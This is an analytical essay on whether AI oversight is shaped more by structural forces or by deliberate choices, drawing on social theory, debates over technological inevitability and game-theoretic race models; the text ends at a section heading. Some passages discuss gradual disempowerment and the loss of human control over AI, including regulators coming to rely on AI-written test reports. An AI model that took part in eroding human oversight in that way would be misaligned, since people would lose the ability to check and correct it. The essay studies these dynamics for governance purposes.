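# Capability Trends or Deliberate Choices: What Determines How AI Oversight Develops

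## What the question asks: oversight, structure and choice

AI oversight is the set of means by which people watch, evaluate, correct, restrict or stop AI systems and those who build them. It includes the tests a company runs before releasing a chatbot, software that halts a misbehaving program, inspectors with a right to see the test results, and courts that can order a product off the market. Some of these means exist only on paper.

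People disagree about why AI oversight develops as it does. Some think the main causes are conditions that no single actor controls, such as yearly gains in AI capability and competition between sellers, in which whoever slows down to check their systems loses ground. Others think the main causes are decisions, such as a board delaying a product or a legislature passing a law or letting it die, and that a different board or legislature would have done otherwise. Someone who holds the first view will try to change the conditions, perhaps through a treaty that binds all the rivals at once, while someone who holds the second may do better to persuade or replace the people in charge.

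### Two kinds of oversight and four outcomes

In technical oversight, a developer or an evaluator checks a system's behaviour through tests, monitoring and review of its outputs and reasoning. For example, engineers at a firm that sells banks an AI system for sorting loan applications might feed it thousands of invented applications, identical except for the applicant's postcode, and look for differences in the answers. External oversight is the oversight of developers by outsiders such as regulators, auditors, courts and treaty bodies. A financial regulator could demand the engineers' records and bar the firm from selling the system until it fixes any fault they reveal.

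The two depend on each other. Most of what the regulator knows comes from the engineers' tests, and the engineers may get time to run those tests only because the regulator will want the records. Either can also exist without the other. A firm may test its systems very well when no outsider is entitled to see the results, and a strict law may cover systems that nobody knows how to test.

"How oversight develops" also combines four outcomes that can have different causes: whether oversight exists, when it arrives, what form it takes, and whether it is adequate to the systems it covers. For example, two countries might both adopt rules for AI lending, one five years before the other. The early country licenses each system before sale, while the late one lets firms publish their own test reports and fines them for lying. In both, inspectors catch a crude bias by postcode but miss a subtle one.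 Here the existence of rules looks structural, since enough angry borrowers would probably push any government to act. The five-year gap might be due to one stubborn minister, and the difference in form to two legal traditions. Both countries miss the subtle bias because of the state of the science of testing, which neither government could have changed quickly.

Unlike the other three, adequacy can change while the overseers do nothing, because it depends on both the oversight and the thing overseen. Inspectors who coped with last year's lending system may fail with the next one, even with the same law and staff. A history of how a determined official got a law passed is therefore evidence about existence and timing, but hardly any evidence about adequacy. Measurements showing that AI systems are getting harder to check are evidence about adequacy, but they don't show whether somebody could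 have regulated those systems earlier.

### Structure and agency

A structural factor is a condition that an actor faces and cannot change alone in the time available, such as rivals' progress or the cost of computing. Agency is an actor's ability to change the outcome by choosing differently in the same conditions. For example, a minister who was free to sign or not sign had no agency in this sense if the result would have been the same either way.

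Social theorists have long argued over the balance between structure and choice, and the extreme positions are the easiest to grasp. Carlyle told an audience in May 1840 that world history is "at bottom the History of the Great Men" (*On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*). He believed that everything people have accomplished is the outward result of those men's thoughts. He stated this as a conviction and did not try to test it.

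Herbert Spencer, in *The Study of Sociology*, quoted that sentence and asked where the great man comes from. If God sends him, history is theology. If he has a natural origin, he is a product of the society that raised him, along with its language, tools and institutions: "Before he can re-make his society, his society must make him." James Watt could not have built a steam engine among people without iron, or in England before lathes existed. Caesar needed disciplined troops and the tactics that earlier Romans had left him. To explain social change by the great man, Spencer thought, is like marvelling at the grain of powder that sets off a cannon while ignoring the charge, the shell and the gun. (Part of his case rests on racial claims about which peoples could produce a Newton. The argument from Watt needs none of them.)

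Spencer's argument shows that great men need the right conditions, but not that the conditions are enough without great men. In his own example, the cannon doesn't fire without the grain of powder. He also conceded that the capable leader really was all-important in early societies that did little but fight, and said the mistake was to assume that this would always be true. On that reading, the weight of individual choice varies with the circumstances.

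Tolstoy argues for an extreme form of the impersonal view in *War and Peace*. He asks why millions of men marched on Russia in 1812, and considers the historians' answers, which include Napoleon's ambition, Tsar Alexander's firmness, a duke's grievance and clumsy diplomacy. He grants that there would have been no war without Napoleon's order to advance. But there would also have been no war if enough French corporals had refused a second term of service, because Napoleon would have had no army to send. Tolstoy concludes that countless causes had to coincide, so no one of them was *the* cause. He calls a king "history's slave", the least free of all people, because everything a king does depends on so many others.

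This argument overlooks how much easier it would have been for Napoleon to stop the war than for thousands of corporals. Napoleon only had to change his mind, while the corporals would each have had to refuse, for their own reasons and at about the same time. It seems fair to measure how structural a cause is by how many people would have to choose differently and whether they could do so together. Tolstoy's remark about rank holds up better against this objection. The head of an AI company depends on investors, engineers, customers and chip suppliers, and may have less room to move than the title suggests.

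Marx took a position between the extremes in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), his account of the coup in which Napoleon's nephew had just overthrown the French republic. He wrote: "Men make their own history, but they do not make it as they please". They act in circumstances inherited from the past, including ideas. The revolutionaries of 1789 borrowed their costumes and phrases from Rome, and those of 1848 borrowed theirs from 1789. In February 1848 the workers of Paris proclaimed a social republic which, on Marx's account, the means and education available at the time could not support, and by the end of June every other class had united to crush them. Marx also refused to explain the coup as the work of a lone adventurer, because saying that he took the nation by surprise does not explain how anyone could surprise thirty-six million people.

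Marx's formula is hard to disagree with because it is so general, and for the same reason it can't be used to determine how much choice the circumstances of 1848 left.

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens later argued that structure is "both the medium and the outcome" of human activities, in a passage reprinted in Generation Online's *The concept of structure*. He rejected the view that structure only sets limits within which people act freely. Institutions last only because their members keep acting in ways that sustain them, and the members can act only by drawing on the institutions. Competition between AI companies fits this description well, because it puts pressure on each company but consists only of what the companies, their investors and their customers do. Giddens (1984), in *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*, also insists that all human beings are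 "knowledgeable agents" who know a lot about the conditions and consequences of their everyday conduct. An executive who cites the race as a reason to cut testing is describing her circumstances and also helping to sustain them.

Margaret Archer, also a British sociologist, thought that Giddens had made it impossible to answer the interesting question of how much structure and action each contribute, because he held that they constitute each other at every moment. She called this mistake "central conflation", as Scambler reports in *Sketches From a Sociologist's Career*. She grouped it with two cruder errors: downward conflation, which reduces people to products of structure, and upward conflation, which reduces structure to the sum of individuals.

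Archer's remedy was to place structure and action in sequence. Structural conditioning "necessarily pre-dates" the actions that preserve or change it, as Scambler summarises her argument in *Sociological Theorists*. Existing structures constrain and enable people, whose actions have both intended and unintended results. Those results either reproduce the old structure, which Archer called morphostasis, or change it, which she called morphogenesis, and the resulting structure conditions the next round of action. Her interest in the problem went back to France, where she judged that the centralised school system had mattered in the 1968 upheaval that nearly brought down the Fifth Republic. The students who revolted had not designed that system, which existed before them.

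Archer also made a stronger claim, in a passage in *The social world as morphogenesis* (2012), that people and structures are separate strata of reality, each with powers the other lacks. Piiroinen (2014), in *For "Central Conflation"*, rejects that division and defends the view Archer attacked, that individuals and society depend on each other too closely to be separated in this way. A study of oversight doesn't need to settle this part of the dispute, because Archer's dating procedure works whatever structures are made of. An investigator can record what a company faced in January, what it did in February, and what had changed by the following year.

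Alexander Wendt brought the problem to the study of states, and Wight notes that discussions of it in international relations "invariably begin" with his article, *The agent-structure problem in international relations theory* (1987). The article compares two schools that both call themselves structural but mean different things by it. Neorealists, who explain what states do largely by the distribution of power among them, take the states as given and treat structure as a limit on their choices. World-system theorists, who start from the world capitalist economy, hold that the structure generates the states. Wendt thought that both schools had missed how states and the system produce one another. To correct this, he adapted structuration theory, a name he used for a family of theories that includes Giddens's, though he drew more on the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar than on Giddens.

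Wendt's distinction also applies to frontier developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Competition may simply constrain a developer that would otherwise test more, in which case the developer would be more careful if competition eased. But competition may also have selected which companies became frontier developers. Frontier training is expensive, and an organisation that wanted three years of testing before each release might never have raised the money for it. If competition has selected companies in this way, easing it might not make them more careful.

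### Early choices and late knowledge

If structure precedes action and action leaves structure behind, today's choices become part of the conditions for later ones. Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make later departures from them difficult. *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) describes the internet's history this way, without using the term. From 1969 a US Defense Department project linked university computers, federal agencies defined the protocols, and universities built the technical foundations. Many private firms entered in the early 1990s, but the protocols stayed and, in Kim's view, preserved the state's ability to regulate. Each network that adopted the protocols had made it harder for the next one to do without them. Under path dependence, choice therefore has more influence early in a technology's life than later.

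A critical juncture is a short period in which choices have unusually large and lasting effects because normal constraints are loose, as they may be after a war or when an industry is new. The idea is easy to misuse, because anyone who finds junctures by looking back from great changes will naturally conclude that the choices made in them were very important. A fair count would also include periods when constraints were just as loose but no great change followed.

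In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can control it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, firms, customers and laws have adapted to the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can reverse at low cost.

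Kim's account of AI seems to describe a hard case of the dilemma. Private laboratories built the foundations with private capital "before the governance question was even on the table", and she cites a Stanford University count in which nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024 came from industry. The companies also have limited knowledge, because they find out what a model can do only after they scale it up, and then adjust. Kim calls the resulting gap structural, but she also writes that the direction AI takes depends on choices people have yet to make.

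Kim's counterexample is genetically modified crops. In the 1990s, she says, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety before deployment, without trying to match the biotechnology firms' research. Regulators can assign the burden of proof without knowing the harms in advance, so such a rule avoids part of the dilemma. But Kim's essay is short and treats governments as a single group, although the United States and the European Union handled these crops quite differently.

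### Four tests

Suppose a developer postpones a new model by six weeks to finish its safety tests. Four questions help determine how much the delay was due to the developer and how much to its situation.

*Would a different choice in the same conditions have changed the outcome?* If a board delayed a release for tests, good evidence would be a rival in nearly the same position that released on schedule, or minutes showing a close board vote. The comparison with a rival is never perfect, since no two companies face quite the same conditions. Even if the board could have voted the other way, the delay had no effect if the tests found nothing and changed nothing.

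*Would different conditions have changed the outcome despite the same choice?* A six-week delay for testing does little harm to a company that is a year ahead of its rivals. If a rival is only two weeks behind, the same delay could send customers to a company that tests less and leave the public worse protected than before. The answer can be yes both here and to the question about choice, just as Tolstoy's war needed both Napoleon's order and an army willing to follow it.

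*Was the choice itself produced by the conditions?* Perhaps the company delayed only because it was so far ahead. Organisation scholars call a version of this problem the "paradox of embedded agency", in which people want to change an institution that has shaped what they want. In *Technological trajectories as an outcome of the structure-agency interplay*, Gherhes, Yu and colleagues study the paradox by comparing AI in Canada and China, based on 125 interviews. In Canada they found stable institutions, a strong focus on research and ethics, and slow commercialisation. In China they found lax regulation and low barriers to entry alongside a market-driven trajectory dominated by digital giants and the government. Such interviews can trace how institutions shape what people attempt, but the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to measure how much freedom to choose the institutions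 left.

Every choice has causes, so this question, taken far enough, can explain away any choice, which is how Spencer used it. It is more useful to ask whether most people in the same post, under the same conditions, would have done the same. If so, the conditions deserve the credit or blame, but if people in similar posts act differently, it matters who is choosing.

*How long did the effect last?* If the developer releases the next model on the old terms, the only effect was a six-week delay. If rivals copy the tests, or a regulator writes them into law, the effect may last for decades. Technological determinism is the family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Some versions allow plenty of choice in the short run and deny only that its effects last. Examples of short-lived effects do not refute those versions.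 But an effect that fades after ten years may still be decisive if the danger was greatest in those years.

### Why there is no single percentage

The result usually doesn't divide into a share due to structure and a share due to choice. A toy example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each company has an oversight score out of ten that depends on how careful its leaders are and how strong the competition is.

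| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Careful leadership | 8 | 4 |
| Careless leadership | 5 | 3 |

Careful leadership adds 3 points under weak competition (8 rather than 5) and 1 point under strong competition (4 rather than 3). Weak competition adds 4 points for a careful company and 2 for a careless one.

When a company falls from 8 to 3, leadership's share of the five lost points depends on which change comes first. If the leaders turn careless first, the score drops from 8 to 5, and competition then takes it down to 3, so leadership accounts for three of the five points, or 60 percent. If competition gets stronger first, the score drops from 8 to 4, and careless leadership takes away only the last point, or 20 percent. Nothing in the table favours one order over the other. Averaging the two shares gives 40 percent, but averaging is a convention, and a different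 convention would give a different number.

In the table, a careful company under strong competition scores 4, below the 5 of a careless company under weak competition, so ranking companies by oversight doesn't show whose leaders are more careful. Suppose an investigator can study only companies under strong competition, because no others exist. The scores are then 4 and 3, and leadership explains the whole difference. Competition explains none of it, since it is the same for every company, although it has halved the careful companies' scores. Comparing companies that face the same competition can't show how that competition affects them all.

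Narrower questions, about a single change from a particular starting point, do have definite answers. Careful leaders would add one point under strong competition, and weaker competition would add two points if the leaders stayed careless.

The table also presents competition as a fact of nature, but it is one only from the position of a single company, since competition consists largely of what the other companies decide. Whether a factor is structural depends on who faces it and over what period. For example, a company may choose to publish a model's trained parameters, which lets anyone with enough hardware run and alter the model. A month later, a regulator has to accept the copies on thousands of machines as a given, because no order can undo them. The capability trend, meaning the measured growth over time in what the best AI systems can do, is likewise a given for a minister in a small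 country, though people at a few companies partly choose it. If that minister passes a law, the law becomes one of the conditions under which the next company plans its next model.

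## The argument that technology and competition leave no choice

A law like that minister's can change a company's plans only if those plans could have been different. In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, published an essay called *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They claim that "humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people choose now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which people can slow with barriers but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor.

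### The Mechanize argument

With its premises numbered, the argument looks like this:

1. Technologies depend on earlier technologies. Nobody could invent the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention soon follows. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and neither knew of the other's work.
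3. Societies with similar problems arrive at similar solutions. When Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for over 10,000 years, but it too had irrigated farms, street grids, tax officials and a standing army.
4. Attempts to do without a technology fail if it gives its users a quick and very large advantage and nothing else does the job nearly as well.
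5. AI that fully replaces human workers gives such an advantage.

If all five hold, somebody will build AI that can do virtually every human job, and a company can only choose whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it.

The argument depends mainly on its premise about failed restraint. Barnett and colleagues support that premise by contrasting nuclear power with nuclear weapons. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, oil, gas and dams, but that nuclear weapons had no substitute. They grant that human cloning looks like an exception, but say that one generation of restraint proves little because cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone much of an advantage.

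They illustrate this advantage with two ways of cleaning rooms. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, and that any country that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind.

Mechanize's business depends on automation, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. This is a reason to examine closely the claim that full automation will outcompete everything else, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The same caution applies to the most detailed reply, Drago's *Technocalvinism*. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to work on behalf of individual people and keep them in the economy.

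Barnett and colleagues also concede that delaying a technology or regulating its use "may be possible", and that only giving it up altogether seems beyond us.

### From inevitable AI to inevitable oversight

Even if all five premises are true, no conclusion about oversight follows from them alone. Cars reached every rich country, and probably would have whatever any one government wanted, but countries still differ in how they test drivers, how often they inspect brakes and how many people die on the roads.

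The argument needs a sixth premise to reach a conclusion about oversight, namely that weakly overseen AI also has an advantage over well-overseen AI that is quick, large and without substitute. If that premise holds, whoever insists on careful checks loses to whoever skips them, just as whoever refuses AI loses to whoever adopts it. Barnett and colleagues neither state nor defend this premise, since their subject is jobs.

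Whether this argument is true depends on how much of a disadvantage the checks create. A rival who skips testing gains little if testing adds a week to a release, but may take most of the customers if it adds a year. Sometimes testing gives a seller the advantage, because customers want it. Airlines don't want uninspected aircraft, and a bank might not want an untested system sorting its loan applications. Where every seller in a market must follow the same rule, a careful seller no longer loses sales there to a careless one.

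Delay also helps overseers more than the image of the stream suggests. If a barrier holds for ten years, researchers might use that time to learn how to test the systems before they arrive. The barrier would then have made oversight adequate when people most needed it, even though the water still reached the valley floor.

### Selection by competition

An account of how competition eliminates careful institutions would make the sixth premise easier to believe. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, developed one in academic work from 2015. He calls it military–economic adaptationism, the thesis that economic and military competition limits which technologies and institutions can persist.

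Dafoe first had to show that technological determinism was worth studying, because scholars mostly used the term as an accusation. When he began his doctorate at Cornell, his department told him that nobody serious held the view. He thinks the label covers several claims, which he went through in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The easiest to accept is *technological politics*, the idea that people build their aims into things. For example, the straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. In this view, technology shapes society, but only because somebody designed it to.

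*Technological momentum* is the idea that a system persists after it is built because people have invested so much in it. A city that has spread out around the car can't easily become a city for walkers. This resembles path dependence, although Dafoe suspects that many claims of path dependence in technology are overstated. Writers such as Jacques Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Langdon Winner made the strongest claims, describing technology as a force with its own direction that people end up serving.

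Dafoe's thesis keeps much of that strong conclusion without assuming that technology has aims of its own. Historians of technology like to say that a new technology only opens a door and people decide whether to go through it, but Dafoe argues that military and economic competition "forces us through". At first, every group is free to use or ignore a new technology. Then one group becomes richer or stronger by using it and can put pressure on the others, for example by underselling them or threatening them with war. The others copy that group or lose resources to it. After enough rounds, most of the remaining groups use the technology, including some that never wanted it.

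This result can happen without anyone intending it and without making people better off on average. Dafoe mentions the agricultural revolution, in which farming spread even though the health and welfare of the typical person probably declined for a very long time afterward.

Selection works faster when the advantage is larger. Suppose one of two equally rich countries adopts a technology and grows by 5 percent a year, while the other refuses it and grows by 2 percent. After ten years, the country that refused still has 43 percent of their combined income, and its share takes about 76 years to fall to 10 percent. If the adopter grows by 30 percent a year instead, that fall takes about nine years. So people who expect AI to cause explosive growth have much more reason to fear selection between countries, at least within their lifetimes, than people who expect it to add a percentage point or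 two to annual growth.

Dafoe also suggests that determinists and their critics talk past each other because they look at history on different scales. Historians and sociologists who study a single invention closely find arguments, dead ends, and rival ideas of what the invention is for. On a larger scale, there are patterns that hardly seem to depend on anyone's decisions. For example, the number of transistors on a chip grew so steadily that people could predict it years ahead, and Germany and Japan, devastated in the Second World War, were back on their pre-war growth paths within a decade. Each side may be right at its own scale, since close study of one invention can't explain these patterns, and the patterns can't explain why a particular firm chose one design.

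AI oversight falls between the two scales. It involves a few companies and governments over perhaps ten or twenty years, so one decision can matter a good deal, but competition is fierce enough that selection matters too. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind partly to advise its leaders, because he thinks the outcome of a crisis often depends on the beliefs and character of a few people. But he also warns against spending effort where the system will fully offset it.

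*Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2024) extends the mechanism from technologies to the institutions of states. Anarchy here means that no government stands above the states. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument: anarchy acts as a filter that only some kinds of institution can pass, and it steers technological change towards whatever makes states competitive, regardless of human welfare. Oversight is also an institution, so the sixth premise applies to countries too: if the filter is strict, states whose regulators slow AI down will fall behind states whose regulators don't.

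Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use both works in a report on how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence. One of the seven possible bottlenecks they list is a deliberate slowdown, through regulation or after accidents, and they write that military and economic competition "might" override it. They add no new evidence for Dafoe's mechanism, and their report isn't an independent check on it because Dafoe is a coauthor. They also write that a large accident or a credible near miss could make further scaling politically or legally impossible even if it remained technically feasible. They don't estimate which force is stronger.

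### Wheels, movable type and solar panels

Drago accepts that technologies depend on earlier ones, but denies that this settles their order. "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields," he writes. When the prerequisites for two technologies exist, either can come first, and people can deliberately build the protective one first, a strategy known as differential technological development. This reply succeeds. For example, people can build better tests for current AI systems before future systems arrive, and whether they do depends largely on who pays for the tests.

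The wheel is Drago's best example against the claims that inventions promptly follow their prerequisites and that societies converge. Barnett and colleagues list it among the things that different civilisations developed independently. The peoples of Mesoamerica knew the wheel but had no carts. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys, and the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long and travelled it on foot. The usual explanation is that they lacked suitable animals to pull carts. Drago doesn't believe it, because people can push a wheelbarrow themselves, and because the Incas had llamas but put loads on their backs instead of having them pull carts.

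A determinist can answer that the wheel was only late, since the Spanish did bring wheeled transport. Or perhaps carts were not much use in that terrain, so people gave up no large advantage by not using them. Drago finds this way of arguing unfalsifiable, because whenever people leave a technology unused, the determinist can say that it was not decisive or that its time had not come.

The charge is fair against the essay's sweeping statements but less so against its claim about restraint. Researchers could test that claim by measuring a technology's advantage before looking at who adopted it, and by setting a time limit. Barnett and colleagues come close to this with cloning, since anyone can predict that a cloned child would take about twenty years to grow up, but they set no time limit for AI.

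Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed type for thousands of characters, while European printers needed only a few dozen letters. The invention transformed Europe and had far smaller effects in China. This is good evidence that a technology's effects depend on the society that receives it, but poor evidence that people chose those effects, because no printer or emperor chose the writing system with printing in mind. Critics of determinism often treat "society shaped the technology" and "somebody could have chosen otherwise" as the same claim, but in this case only the first is true.

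Some critics of the Mechanize essay point to single events, such as the night in 1983 when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false. If one person's decision can matter that much, they argue, small differences should accumulate over the centuries and cause histories to diverge. But whether differences accumulate or fade is the point in dispute, and the post-war recoveries of Germany and Japan suggest that the effects of even enormous shocks sometimes fade. The critics' argument is strongest for events whose effects could not be reversed, such as a nuclear war or a permanent loss of control over AI, and weak for the date of an invention that another team would have made a year later.

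Drago argues that people can create substitutes for a technology, in reply to the claim that restraint fails when none exists. For a long time solar and wind power couldn't compete with coal. Governments and investors paid for them anyway, and manufacturers learned to produce more cheaply as they produced more, until renewable energy could compete on cost. So whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on earlier choices.

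This is a good point, but energy was a favourable case. Electricity from solar panels runs a kettle as well as electricity from coal, so buyers gave up little by switching. Drago wants AI that assists workers to compete with AI that replaces them as solar power competed with coal, but an employer who wants to eliminate staff won't find the two interchangeable. He admits that he can't guarantee success. The analogy may suit oversight better. If developers could build systems that were nearly as capable as the best and much easier to check, a careful buyer would give up little by choosing them, and the sixth premise would begin to fail.

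Drago also argues that the current AI boom was a choice. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have paid better, and OpenAI's early funding came from donors who expected no return. He concludes that such decisions brought general AI decades closer. His evidence for "decades" is that experts have sharply shortened their forecasts since 2020, but they might have done so for other reasons.

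### Constructivists and the politics of inevitability

The scholars who told Dafoe that determinism was a straw man were social constructivists, who study how groups of people settle what a technology is for and what form it takes. The Dutch sociologist Wiebe Bijker made the bicycle their standard example. Early makers and riders disagreed about what a bicycle should be, and physics did not determine which design won. The air-filled tyre was first meant to reduce vibration. Sporting cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, ridiculed it until riders began winning races with it.

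Bijker's case supports the constructivists on the long period when several designs were possible. The outcome fits Dafoe's argument fairly well, because once one group of riders had gained a measurable advantage, other groups' opinions of the tyre no longer mattered much.

Critics also object to the political effects of believing that a technology is inevitable. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars widely recognise an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, and credits Winner with the first analysis of its political implications. Winner therefore appears on both sides of the argument, since he described technology as autonomous and also worried about what that meant for citizens. People who think a technology is bound to come have little reason to debate whether they want it. That effect is harmful, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. The objection is stronger when the belief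 helps to make itself true, as when an executive cites the race as a reason to cut testing.

### Whether losers disappear

Competition does not always remove uncompetitive institutions. Very small states such as Monaco, Andorra and San Marino still exist, as does Liechtenstein, which disbanded its army in 1868.

Selection between institutions seems to have happened. In *Institutional selection in international relations*, Spruyt (1994) argued that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over other ways of organising politics because they combined more rational economies with a greater capacity to wage war. The Hanseatic League, a federation of trading towns that once fought kings, no longer exists, while Liechtenstein survives as a sovereign territorial state. So selection may explain why nearly all political units now look like states, but not which ones survive.

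Micro-states last mainly because their neighbours leave them alone. Since 1945 few states have tried to conquer and absorb a recognised country, partly because governments made rules against it and sometimes enforced them. How strongly competition eliminates weak states therefore depends partly on rules that states have agreed to, and they could agree to different ones.

Genewein and colleagues write that actors who resist powerful technologies "tend to lose influence or disappear". These two outcomes have very different implications for oversight. A country could insist on strict checks, grow more slowly than its neighbours, and still survive with contented citizens, but it would have little say over how frontier developers elsewhere test their systems. The micro-states are counterexamples to the claim that nobody can refuse, but not to the claim that refusing changes little for anyone else.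 A company that runs out of money, however, closes or gets a new owner, so selection is probably much stricter among developers than among the states that regulate them.

### Losing influence without anyone choosing it

Competition can weaken oversight without defeating anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of society through many small changes, none of them a decision to give up control. Jedlička (2026) summarises this account in *Why do we need social singularity* before arguing against it. In this account, AI systems replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, AI-generated material crowds out what people make, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an efficient state with little place for democratic participation. Over time, institutions stop serving human interests, and the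 change becomes practically irreversible.

Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. A regulator with too few inspectors might let an AI system read the developers' test reports, which other AI systems wrote. The reports would get read faster, and fewer mistakes would slip through. Ten years later, the law would be the same and the regulator would still exist, but nobody working there could judge a report without the system's help. An inspector who refused to use it would only have fallen behind. The process is structural, as Tolstoy thought war was, because very many people would have to refuse at about the same time to stop it.

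Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that in this account and others like it, all feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects negative feedback too, in which harm provokes a reaction that limits it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and more recently screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to diverge because their institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict global and permanent disempowerment.

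Jedlička is surely right that people will resist, since some already do. Their resistance is much less certain to change the outcome. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he uses his historical cases as aids to thought, without measuring how often such movements succeed. Conflict also doesn't always strengthen oversight. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and who would use their money and votes to defend those companies.

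Kulveit and colleagues answer that an AI-equipped security apparatus would keep a revolt in check. Strikes also work only while the employer needs the strikers. The screenwriters could stop productions because the studios still needed scripts from people. If AI takes over more of the work each year, the same strike has less effect each year. Drago sees a similar time limit on his own project, since companies have more reason to build AI that assists people while ordinary people still have money to spend. On this view, resistance has the best chance early, when the harm is still small and hardest to prove, so workers and consumers face the same problem that Collingridge described for regulators.

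## Models of competition: when a developer or state has a real choice

A worker, company or country that is considering holding back has to guess what the others will do. Game theory, the mathematics of such situations, gives a fairly exact way to tell when the structure of the situation determines the result. In a game, each player picks a move and gets a payoff that depends on everyone's moves. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no player could do better by changing only their own move.

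If every player has one move that is best whatever the others do, the structure of the game determines the outcome, and replacing one sensible player with another would not change it. But many games have two or more stable outcomes. Which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other and whether they believe each other's promises.

### A race with and without inspectors

Suppose two developers each choose whether to finish their safety tests before release (restraint) or to race. The table shows one developer's payoffs, using invented numbers. The other developer's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

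| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is always better, so both developers race and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a developer who is certain that the rival will hold back still does better by racing.

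If inspectors catch a lone racer with probability *q* and impose a penalty of 4, racing alone yields 4 − 4*q* on average, while mutual restraint still yields 3. When *q* exceeds 1/4, neither developer gains by abandoning mutual restraint, so catching one lone racer in three is enough.

Mutual racing remains stable too, since these inspectors punish only a developer who races alone. A developer's best choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do. Take *q* = 1/2, so that racing alone yields 2, and let *p* be the probability that the rival chooses restraint. Restraint yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above 1/2. A developer who puts *p* at 0.4 should race (1.4 against 1.2), and one who puts it at 0.6 should choose restraint (1.8 against 1.6). A convincing public promise of restraint might raise a rival's estimate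 from 0.4 to 0.6, though the same promise would have achieved nothing in the game without inspectors.

The outcome also depends on whom the rule punishes. If inspectors fine anyone they catch racing, alone or not, joint racing gives each developer an expected payoff of only 1 − 4*q*. When *q* is above 1/4, this is less than the 0 a lone restrainer gets, so restraint is the best move whatever the rival does. The outcome is again structural, but now it favours oversight. If inspectors also wrongly fine a restrained developer with probability *f*, mutual restraint is stable only when *q* exceeds *f* by more than 1/4.

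Each developer has to take *q* as given, but somebody chose it. When a legislature pays for inspectors, or two companies agree to admit them, they change the structure of the game for every later player.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) Each economy's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient". If safety work slows the growth of capability, an economy that pauses alone loses security, and both sides cut safety work to the lowest viable level. This result follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for a disaster. The paper's explanation is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing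 control of AI is a future one.

Including the risk of disaster can change the game. If racing in the table without inspectors carries a probability *d* of a disaster that destroys everything the racer gained, the payoff from racing alone is 4(1 − *d*). This is less than 3 when *d* is above 1/4, so the risk deters racing alone, as inspectors would. A chief executive who puts the risk at 10 percent faces a prisoner's dilemma (3.6 against 3), but one who puts it at 40 percent does not (2.4 against 3), even if their companies are in identical positions. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers set their own probability of doom with a slider.

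The case for racing also depends on the winner ending up much better off than the loser. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between a moratorium, with a safety level of 1, and a race, with a safety level of 0.85. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If 0.85 is the chance of avoiding disaster and a disaster counts as 0, two evenly matched countries that both pause each get 1 − *W*/2 on average, while a country that races alone gets at most 0.85, even if racing guarantees victory. So neither gains by racing alone if *W* is below 0.3.

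*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view of racing's supporters that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. One of its objections is that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If a rival reacts this way, the real choice may be between both sides restraining, with a payoff of 3, and both racing, with a payoff of 1. Both this objection and the opposite view need evidence about how rivals behave.

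### Racing to the Precipice

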